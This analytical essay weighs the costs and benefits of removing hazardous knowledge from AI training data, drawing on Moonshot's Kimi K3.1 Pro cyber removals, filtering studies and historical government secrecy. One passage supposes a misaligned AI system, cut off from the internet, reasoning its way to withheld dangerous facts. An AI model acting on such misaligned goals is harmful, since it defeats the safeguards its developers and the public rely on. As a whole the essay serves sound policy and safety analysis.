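The largest public attempt to restrict a leading open-weight model came in October 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3, released in July, with much more training after pretraining. Most of this extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

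As this training grew, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to security material mixed into the general text of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

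To measure the effect of the removals, Moonshot trained a comparable version without them and gave both an in-house test. Each task presented a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin also gives the scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
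| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5 |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the gain. The released model was still far better at exploiting software than its predecessor.

Even the figure of one-sixth is uncertain. Moonshot has not published the test, but all four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), which suggests that the test had 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks because of the removals, and a second run of the same test could easily differ by that much. The released model solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3, a difference that is much less likely to be due to chance.

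### Why so much of the ability remained

Part of this result has a simpler explanation than the model working out withheld knowledge by reasoning. Moonshot started from the finished Kimi K3 and changed only the later stages of training. Whatever K3 had learned about computer security in pretraining was still in the weights, and further training in programming could teach the model to use it better. *Deep Ignorance* removed its subject from pretraining onwards, so the two cases test different things.

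The other part of the explanation is that exploiting software is largely a skill that overlaps with ordinary programming. A programmer who repairs a crash has to read unfamiliar code, guess what went wrong, try an input and study the result. Someone attacking the program does much the same. Moonshot kept the exercises that teach these skills because the skills are what its customers pay for.

Independent tests fit this explanation. They show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better than Kimi K3 at carrying out long tasks but only a little better at answering hard questions. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models' scores, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical tasks for coding agents, rose from 13% to 67%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult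 academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%, and the score on a set of physics problems rose from 23% to 25%.

Its scores on security tests rose as its coding improved, from 58% to 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA and from 41% to 64% on the Cyber Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed the Cyber Index to measure how well agents find and repair flaws, which is defensive work. These gains therefore help anyone securing old software, and Maier reports that Moonshot uses this as an argument for open release. But an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so a developer can't expect to remove all of the offensive ability while keeping all of the defensive ability.

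Kimi K3's test results suggest what a real gap in knowledge might look like. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two government institutes ran before the model's weights were released in July. In one test, the models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals did not affect its results.

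The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested a reason. An adviser to the US government had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a collection of its models' answers would contain plenty of programming but very little about exploits. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's filters accidentally restricted what K3 learned. The accusation is unproven, and other explanations are possible, such as too little training on long tasks. By October, K3's successor had largely made up for whatever K3 lacked in July, even though security material had been deliberately removed from the added training.

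### The outside test of K3.1 Pro

The UK institute tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Moonshot published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) used three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into step by step. K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

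Outsiders have only the released version, so they can measure how capable it is but not how much effect the removals had. Moonshot's own comparison is the only evidence of that effect. Publishing the test, or letting an institute run it on both versions, would show whether the 9.5-point difference is real without releasing the more dangerous weights.

Moonshot could fairly reply that it kept its promise. It said that K3.1 Pro would remain behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. But the promise limits the model's abilities only relative to those of closed models, so as closed models improve, it allows Moonshot to release more dangerous open ones. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in offensive computer security. In December, it found that the gap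 had broadly held while open models had become more capable. A developer that wanted an absolute limit would have to say in advance which tasks its open models must fail.

### Where reasoning can replace missing knowledge

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a single example from software, a field where withheld information is unusually easy to reconstruct. Whether advances in reasoning weaken a given kind of restriction depends on how a person or a machine would find out the missing fact.

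Mathematics is the extreme case, because the starting points are public and a system can test an argument entirely on a computer. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Filtering the training data could not have withheld that proof, because nobody had written it yet.

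The same holds for discoveries that can do harm. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, working with a researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that was not yet in use. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which specialists had missed in two years of studying HAWK. A developer who wanted to prevent such a discovery by restricting knowledge would have to remove the mathematics behind it, which designers of secure systems also need.

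An attempt to exploit a software program either works or fails, usually within seconds, and a model can make thousands of attempts on a copy. Reinforcement learning works well with such quick, clear results, so a model can learn through practice what its developer removed from its training text. Computer security is therefore a poor candidate for restriction unless the developer also controls what the model practises on.

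Answers come more slowly in biology. Whether a virus grows in a certain kind of cell depends on many conditions, no theory predicts it well, and the experiment takes days or weeks. Much of the work also relies on tacit knowledge, the judgement people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that even nuclear weapons design depends on it so heavily that the ability could die out if nobody practised. The Livermore physicists are not a counterexample, because they worked on paper and had experts to answer their test requests.

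A model with no access to a laboratory can propose many reasons why an experiment failed, but it can't determine which is right by reasoning alone. Withholding facts offers less protection when a malicious user can carry out the experiment and report the result, because the model can then rule out some explanations and suggest what to try next. The user still needs equipment, time and practical skill, and each wrong guess adds days, so the missing facts make the work slower and more likely to fail, but not impossible. Laboratories that run experiments automatically under a model's direction would remove some of that delay.

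Whether better reasoning matters also depends on who lacks the fact. An attacker will take the cheaper way to get it:

cost of a missing fact = the smaller of (cost of looking it up, cost of working it out).

Most of what a developer would remove from the vaccine assistant is already easy to look up, so a human attacker gains little from a model that can derive the same facts. A misaligned system without internet access may be unable to look them up and have to derive them instead. Advances in reasoning therefore weaken restriction most in that case.

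Measurements of how model size affects the ability to work out withheld knowledge are mixed so far. In Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments and in the tests of GRAM, restriction left larger models further behind unrestricted models of the same size. But the larger GRAM models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. These comparisons measure how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to what a system could work out in a week of deliberate effort. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

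A developer might use the keystone principle to choose what to remove as models improve. General explanations of why a virus behaves as it does are poor candidates, because a capable model can rebuild them from textbooks and vaccine researchers need them every day. Better candidates are results that required experiments, such as which of many plausible changes to a virus had an effect. A model cannot derive these from theory, and they take up far less of the literature. Finding them would take experts who know which results the others depend on, because a classifier that looks for hazardous-sounding text cannot identify those dependencies.

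## Removing too much

A developer who cannot tell which facts an attacker would need can remove everything near the dangerous subject to be safe. Government officials often handle doubt the same way, which leads to over-classification, or marking information secret when its release would do no real harm. People who work within the classification system have complained about this for decades.

### Half, three-quarters or nine-tenths

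The best-known estimates of over-classification come from officials who had read many secret documents. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put over-classification at about half, and William Leonard, who then oversaw the classification system, thought it might be more. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

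These figures are the impressions of officials who had read different documents, and none of them was reporting on a random sample. Inspections give firmer numbers. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined. But the most common error was a missing list of sources, so 34% is not a rate of over-classification. The office also examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to mark secret and found eight deficient. Three either lacked specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide, and an employee with a vague guide and a deadline will tend to classify.

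A bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reviewed the whole US secrecy system and reported in 1997. Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than what they may do. The government publishes most regulations so that people can comply, but citizens cannot see what secrecy keeps from them. The commission also argued that too much secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets, because officials stop taking classification markings seriously.

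Official cost figures are a poor guide to the extent of the problem. Price (2018), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, quotes an estimate from the fiscal year 2017 report of more than $18.39 billion a year for the classification system. Later figures are erratic. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether the drop by 2023 reflected lower spending or different accounting. Some older totals also left out the agencies that classify most. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) noted that the published figures for 2009 excluded the CIA and the large Pentagon intelligence agencies, whose classification costs were classified.

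Even complete figures would cover only what the government spends on keeping secrets, not the value of what people could have done with the information.

### Blame for leaks, none for needless secrecy

Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro examined the causes of over-classification in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Officials who fail to protect a secret may lose a clearance or a career, but they risk almost nothing by stamping a harmless memo "Secret", because agencies seldom check such decisions and hardly ever punish anyone for them. Classifying a document also takes little effort and can hide an embarrassing mistake.

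The effect on decisions is easy to work out. Let *p* be the chance that a document is dangerous, *L* the cost of releasing a dangerous document, and *K* the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding the document makes sense if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*, or equivalently *p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *K*, for example, an official should withhold any document with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. But the public and other agencies bear *K*. For an official who bears some of *L* and none of *K*, the threshold is zero, so any conceivable danger justifies classifying a document. The Obama administration's classification order bars officials from classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need, but it does not change the consequences for an official who guesses wrong.

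AI developers have similar incentives. If a model helps someone make a weapon, regulators and journalists will ask what was in its training data. But a vaccine researcher who gets a vague answer because a filter removed too much virology will probably blame an ordinary weakness of the model. Unlike government agencies, developers have a competitive reason not to remove too much, because dissatisfied customers can leave. That protects popular subjects such as programming better than small ones such as virology.

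The filter in *Deep Ignorance* leaned towards removal from the start. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label some of the classifier's training examples, and their instructions told it to count borderline text as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, the removal threshold of 0.0105 would imply that missing a hazardous document was

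(1 − 0.0105) / 0.0105 ≈ 94

times as bad as deleting a harmless one. For text that could help someone start a pandemic, a ratio of 94 may even be too low. But the researchers did not derive the threshold from an estimate of either cost. They wanted to find out whether filtering could work at all, and for that purpose it was reasonable to remove too much. A company that copied the setting for a commercial model would need a better reason.

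### The cost of secret patents

The economist Daniel Gross measured some of the losses that security budgets leave out. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields like radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government cancelled nearly all the orders together when the war ended, so Gross could trace what happened to the inventions afterwards and compare them with others that had never been secret.

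*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) found that the secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. They also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder to bring products to market. Later work on the same orders found that the affected companies had moved their patenting into other fields, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended.

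A training filter does less damage than a secrecy order, because the text it removes stays in libraries and on the web. But both harm people who would have built on the missing knowledge, most of whom never learn what they have lost. Gross's finding about companies also suggests that, over time, young researchers may choose other fields over virology if AI assistants are poor at it and excellent in most of biology.

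### When 98% of what a filter removes is harmless

Filters would remove a lot of harmless text even if developers had perfect incentives, because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a developer's one million documents are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter would remove 950 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
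|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Kept | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter correctly classifies 95% of harmful documents and 95% of harmless ones, yet about 98% of the documents it removes are harmless (49,950 of 50,900). To reduce that share to 50%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to less than 0.1%.

A second check on the flagged documents greatly reduces the number of harmless ones removed. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the two checks together remove about 900 hazardous documents and 2,500 harmless ones. The harmless share of the removed text falls to 73%, and the developer keeps more than 47,000 harmless documents that the first check alone would have removed, but the number of hazardous documents that get through rises from 50 to about 98.

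*Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result. The keyword list alone removed roughly 8.3 million (9.36%) of the about 89 million documents in the final training stage. Adding the classifier reduced this to about 4.4 million (4.96%), or 1.8 million at the looser threshold of 0.5.

Nobody knows how many of those documents were hazardous, because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data. Labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. In tests, about half of the documents the keyword list flagged were hazardous, but so were more than a third of all the test documents. Hazardous documents are much rarer among ordinary web pages. The list flagged 8.42% of the web pages in the main training stage, so even if one page in a hundred had been hazardous, at least 88% of the flagged pages would have been harmless.

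### A basketball tournament and a hepatitis study

O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen examples of what the filter removed even with the classifier's second check. They included a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, often because of articles about the pandemic.

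Losing an article about basketball does no harm, since thousands of others remain, but losing medical texts matters more. The medical texts removed include a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a report on why patients reject transplanted lungs, and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections. Most of the text removed in the final stage came from a collection of scientific papers.

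A filter's mistakes fall mainly on subjects that share a vocabulary with the dangerous one, so a filter that removes 5% of all documents may remove most of the training text about hepatitis. Removing a random 5% would barely affect a large model, because most facts appear in many places.

Better filters make fewer such mistakes. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and judged that these matched the weapons-related content they wanted to remove. Their classifier removed only documents that scored above 0.939. Scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable, but this filter was probably much more selective than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It also removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

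### What general tests miss

Supporters of filtering can reply that it does little visible damage, since general scores barely moved in *Deep Ignorance* or in the tests by Chen and colleagues. They would argue that if filters removed a great deal of useful knowledge, somebody would have measured the loss.

This is good evidence that filtering leaves a model's general intelligence intact. But a broad exam can hide the loss of a small subject, as it did with virology under the unlearning method RMU. The MMLU exam covers 57 subjects. If each counted equally and a model fell from 45% to the guessing level of 25% in one of them, its overall score would drop by

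(45 − 25) / 57 ≈ 0.35 points.

A difference that small would disappear among the ordinary variations between training runs, even though the model had lost the whole subject.

Some tests also exclude the harmless subjects most at risk of being lost. To check whether their models had kept harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlapped too much with the hazardous test. That made sense for their experiment, which needed to separate clearly what the model should lose from what it should keep. But the developer of a vaccine assistant cannot tell from the results how much harmless virology the models lost. The researchers warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

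Where researchers have looked near the boundary, they have found damage. The medical filter that Rathi and Radford built cost their models a little biology, and when Chen and colleagues tried more aggressive thresholds, the main losses were in chemistry and biology. There is also a hint in the MMLU scores from *Deep Ignorance*:

| Check used in the final training stage | MMLU, two models each (%) |
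|---|---|
| No filter at any stage (one model) | 44.9 |
| Keyword list only | 43.2 and 43.2 |
| Keyword list and classifier | 44.8 and 43.9 |

The two models that used only the keyword list in the final stage each lost about 1.7 points, while the two that also used the second check lost 0.1 and 1.0 points. With so few models, some of this difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the millions of extra deleted documents had contained something useful.

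A developer could directly measure how much useful knowledge filtering removes by having virologists write a few hundred harmless questions from their daily work and comparing how a filtered and an unfiltered model answer them. This would cost very little compared with training the models.

### Defenders lose the same knowledge

People who protect others from a danger usually need to understand it. A doctor treating an infection and an attacker trying to cause one use some of the same biology, so a filter that works well against the attacker will also remove knowledge the doctor needs.

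The clearest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, where filtering made correct answers to common health questions about ten times rarer. A real developer would not remove all of medicine, but the experiment shows how thoroughly a good filter removes the beneficial uses of what it targets.

Filtering can also make a model's refusals less precise. The researchers trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with individual words removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. But models that had never learned medicine were poor at telling its branches apart, for example neurology from infectious disease. A developer who has filtered out a broad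 subject therefore cannot easily teach the model to discuss the safe parts of that subject and refuse the rest.

Restriction may hinder defenders more than it hinders a capable attacker. An attacker can try several models, needs only one that helps, and is willing to retrain it or feed it stolen papers. A hospital's staff normally use whichever system their employer has approved, in the way its developer intended.

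Restriction can still hinder attackers more than defenders. Defenders can prove who they are, so the developer of a closed model can give them separate access to what it withholds from everyone else. The attackers whom restriction stops most reliably are beginners, who depend on the model for basic explanations that a professional defender already knows.

The balance therefore differs between fields. Research on making viruses more dangerous involves a fairly small number of trained specialists in known laboratories. Few people would lose much if general models lacked its results. Many more would lose out in computer security, because almost every organisation has software to defend and most have no specialist. The skill of finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, as the tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. If it were removed, a small company that relies on an open-weight model to check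 its website would lose that protection and have no developer to ask for an exemption.

### A test for a restriction

A restriction is worth having if the harm it averts is greater than the value of the uses it prevents. Time matters on both sides, because a restriction may stop protecting anyone long before it stops getting in the way. Let

- *H* be the harm averted per month while the restriction works;
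- *D* be the number of months for which it works;
- *U* be the value of the legitimate uses lost per month;
- *M* be the number of months for which it stays in force.

The restriction passes if

*H* × *D* > *U* × *M*.

*H* should include only harm that an attacker could not have done another way, such as with a textbook or a competing model. *D* ends when the same help becomes available elsewhere. For a closed model, that may happen when someone releases an equally capable model without the restriction. For an open-weight model, it may happen when someone first publishes a retrained copy, since nobody else then has to repeat the retraining.

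Suppose the developer of the vaccine assistant thinks that leaving out a set of papers reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000 each month. The expected benefit is $100,000 a month. Without the papers, 500 researchers each lose an hour a month, worth $80, which comes to $40,000. If the restriction works for 12 months but stays in force for 36, the totals are

benefit: $100,000 × 12 = $1.2 million

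cost: $40,000 × 36 = $1.44 million.

The restriction fails the test. If the developer reviews and lifts it after 12 months, the cost falls to $480,000 and the restriction passes easily.

These numbers are invented, and *H* is especially hard to estimate. A tenfold error in the chance of disaster would outweigh everything else in the calculation. People who think the danger is extreme can reasonably argue that preventing one catastrophe would justify decades of inconvenience. That argument supports withholding text that helps an attacker, but not text about lung transplants, for which *H* is close to zero however terrible a pandemic would be.

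The test is therefore most useful for comparing a stricter restriction with a looser one. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list alone deleted nearly four million more documents in the final stage than the list and classifier together. Yet models trained with either filter scored close to chance on the fill-in questions about hazardous biology, so the extra deletions had a drawback and no clear benefit. The paper's comparison of filters omits the looser threshold of 0.5, so it does not show whether the developer could have kept another 2.6 million documents just as safely.

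### Review dates and appeals

Governments have long dealt with restrictions that outlast their purpose. In the United States, most records of permanent value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency has obtained an exemption, and exempt records come up for declassification again at 50 and 75 years. The Moynihan commission proposed ending secrecy after ten years unless the agency certified that the information was still sensitive, and after 30 years in almost every case.

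Deadlines for declassifying records have little effect without staff to meet them. The Information Security Oversight Office counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification in 2024. More than a third were answering freedom of information requests, and 390 worked on automatic declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes 9/11 Commission records that are still secret and close to their 25-year review. They include a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents had received about al-Qaeda, which the commission wanted the public to see.

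AI developers would need far shorter periods, but they could review the list of removed subjects each time they train a new model, which they do every year or so. The simplest rule would be to drop every subject from the list before the next pretraining run unless somebody gave a current reason to keep it. Reviewers would ask whether attackers can now get the same help elsewhere, and whether the field has become more important to legitimate users. Without such a rule, a developer will probably reuse the old filter, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving it alone.

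Appeals correct individual mistakes between reviews. Under the classification order, officials who hold a secret document can challenge its marking without being punished, and members of the public can ask for a review. In its first two decades, the interagency panel that hears appeals released more information from most of the documents it decided on. This suggests that agencies had withheld too much, although people tend to appeal the most doubtful cases.

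An appeal against a training filter is harder to arrange, because the people affected cannot see what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had removed as a precaution. This is understandable, since a collection of everything a filter considers dangerous would help an attacker find dangerous material. But it also prevents people who wrote or read wrongly removed papers from objecting.

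A small panel of outside specialists could examine a random sample of the removed text in confidence. A sample of 400 documents would be enough to estimate the harmless share to within about five percentage points, and one virologist could read that many abstracts in a week or two. Because mistakes cluster, the panel should sample each neighbouring field separately. Goitein and Shapiro recommended similar spot checks for government officials who classify documents, along with small cash rewards for employees who successfully challenged a marking. A developer could likewise pay users who find harmless questions that a filtered model cannot answer, as software companies pay people who report security flaws.

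When an appeal succeeds, the developer also needs a way to restore the missing papers. The developer of a closed model can put them in a searchable library straight away. Rathi and Radford think a developer could also train withheld material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. Users of an open-weight model would have to wait for the next release or supply the missing text themselves.

AI may make reviews cheaper for both governments and AI developers. The Public Interest Declassification Board reports that the CIA demonstrated tools in July 2025 for speeding up parts of its declassification work, and that a research laboratory was testing AI models on real records. An AI developer could have a large, expensive model reread everything a cheap filter had removed, since that is only a few per cent of the training data. The developer would still have to train a model on the result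 to test it, because a similar recheck backfired for Chen and colleagues.

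## When the withheld knowledge was needed

When a filter removes harmless text, it mostly inconveniences people. Secrecy does more serious damage when it keeps information from people who are handling the danger or whose job is to stop it.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project designed the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico and purified uranium for it at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, workers were allowed to know only what their own job required, and small teams could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Managers divided up blueprints so that no one person could see what the whole plant was for. Most workers did not know what their plant made, and at one Oak Ridge plant officials gave them a plausible but false explanation.

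The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled what these rules led to. Staff at Oak Ridge were trying to separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, but kept mismeasuring how much they had. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to see what they were doing. The Army objected, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode.

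The Army had considered this danger, and its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. Uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount in a bomb, which Feynman put at less than a hundredth. The radiation could kill people nearby, though there would be no nuclear explosion like a bomb's.

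Feynman then toured the plant himself and found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a room with many boxes of uranium in it, but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the wall.

The precautions were simple. Staff had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these instructions without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how the danger worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes, then let him explain.

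Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve should cause a dangerous build-up. When they showed Feynman the blueprints a few months later, he could not read them. He pointed to a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that his question had exposed a real flaw. Feynman did not know the plant well enough to find the flaw himself, but the engineers could find it once they knew about the hazard.

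Feynman, who enjoyed a good story, told this one about thirty years later, but other sources support parts of it. The National Park Service records that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The official Los Alamos history, in its chapter *Weapon Physics Division*, describes tests of what would happen if water flooded enriched uranium. In one test, the chain reaction started sooner than the physicists expected and became intense before they could lower the water. A similar accident happened at Oak Ridge in 1958. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident*, uranium solution had leaked through a valve into pipes that operators were about to drain of water. The solution came out before the water and started a chain reaction, which exposed eight workers to radiation. These accidents show that the danger was real, but Feynman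 is still the main source for the argument with the colonel.

### Did secrecy slow the bomb down?

Feynman also described a case in which ignorance made people slow rather than unsafe. The Army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculating machines, without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. They also began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision.

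Some of this ninefold improvement had other causes. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and the group learned to run two or three problems at once. Templeton (2023), in *Richard P. Feynman*, writes that the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, and credits the mathematician Naomi Livesay with programming the machines and leading their operators.

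People who worked on the Manhattan Project disagreed about the overall effect of compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if compartmentalization had not kept people from putting two facts together. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought it made people more efficient by keeping them from working on other people's problems. Neither claim can be tested. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded that the officers had to be strict, but said that secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

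The need-to-know rules also failed to prevent the most damaging leaks, since they don't protect against a spy who needs the information for his work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Soviet spying was most successful at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, learned much of what he passed on.

### Two hijackers and several agencies

At Oak Ridge, one office was exposed to a danger that another office knew about. Before 11 September 2001, different offices each held a few facts about the same two men, and the facts were alarming mainly in combination.

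According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. The CIA did not ask the State Department to put either man on its watchlist. The two settled in San Diego under their own names.

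In June 2001 FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, looked at photographs from Kuala Lumpur with a CIA analyst. The analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it. Mihdhar and Hazmi went on the watchlist only in late August, when they were already in the country. An FBI agent working on the *Cole* case then asked to join the search for Mihdhar. Headquarters refused, citing the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The commission concluded that the official who refused had misunderstood those rules. On 11 September the two men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

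The commission thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot, though nobody can be sure. It also criticized the need-to-know rule more generally, because the rule depends on someone being able to tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In this case, the CIA officers who knew about the visa did not know what the FBI was looking for, and the FBI agents did not know what to ask for.

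However, giving more people access would not have been enough. The CIA's inspector general later found that some 50 to 60 people at the agency had read at least one of the cables about the two men's travel. The agency could have acted on the information, but nobody made sure the names reached the watchlist.

### Wider sharing and two large leaks

The commission recommended that agencies share more, and after the attacks they did. The State Department, for instance, made its diplomatic cables searchable on a secret military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of the cables and many military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks. An analyst in Iraq had no need for most of the cables, such as one about Iceland that was among the first to be published.

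In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was found to have posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The Air Force inspector general reported that his unit had been giving support staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Feynman had done much the same with his machine operators, but he had permission and was telling one group what its own numbers meant. The inspector general found that the unit's briefings contained more classified detail than the staff needed and made it less clear who should see what.

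Wider access made both leaks possible, but weak oversight also contributed. Manning could copy an entire database without setting off an alarm, and some of Teixeira's supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need but had not fully reported it. President Obama's Executive Order 13587 (2011), a response to the WikiLeaks disclosures, kept the aim of sharing information but required agencies to monitor more closely how their staff used classified networks. Teixeira's later leak suggests that such monitoring is hard to carry out.

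### Does a model need to know what it should refuse?

An AI system that knows nothing about a danger may be like the workers at Oak Ridge. It might fail to recognise a harmful request, or help with something dangerous because it looks ordinary. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with toxic text, meaning insults, threats and hate speech.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models on differently selected text. Models trained on data with the toxic text filtered out produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. A developer who wants a model to moderate a discussion forum may therefore do better to leave the toxic text in.

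Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues found a related effect in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained small models on ordinary web text with varying amounts of material from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity, so the researchers could steer them away from it more precisely. After steering, a model with about a tenth of its training data from 4chan was less toxic than one trained on clean text and steered the same way.

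In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found that training only on the safest text did not produce the safest model. They got better results by rewriting harmful passages to add context and warnings, adding examples of refusals, and marking harmful text so the model could learn to tell it apart. Together, these measures reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is close to Feynman's approach at Oak Ridge, since the model learns about the danger together with what to do about it.

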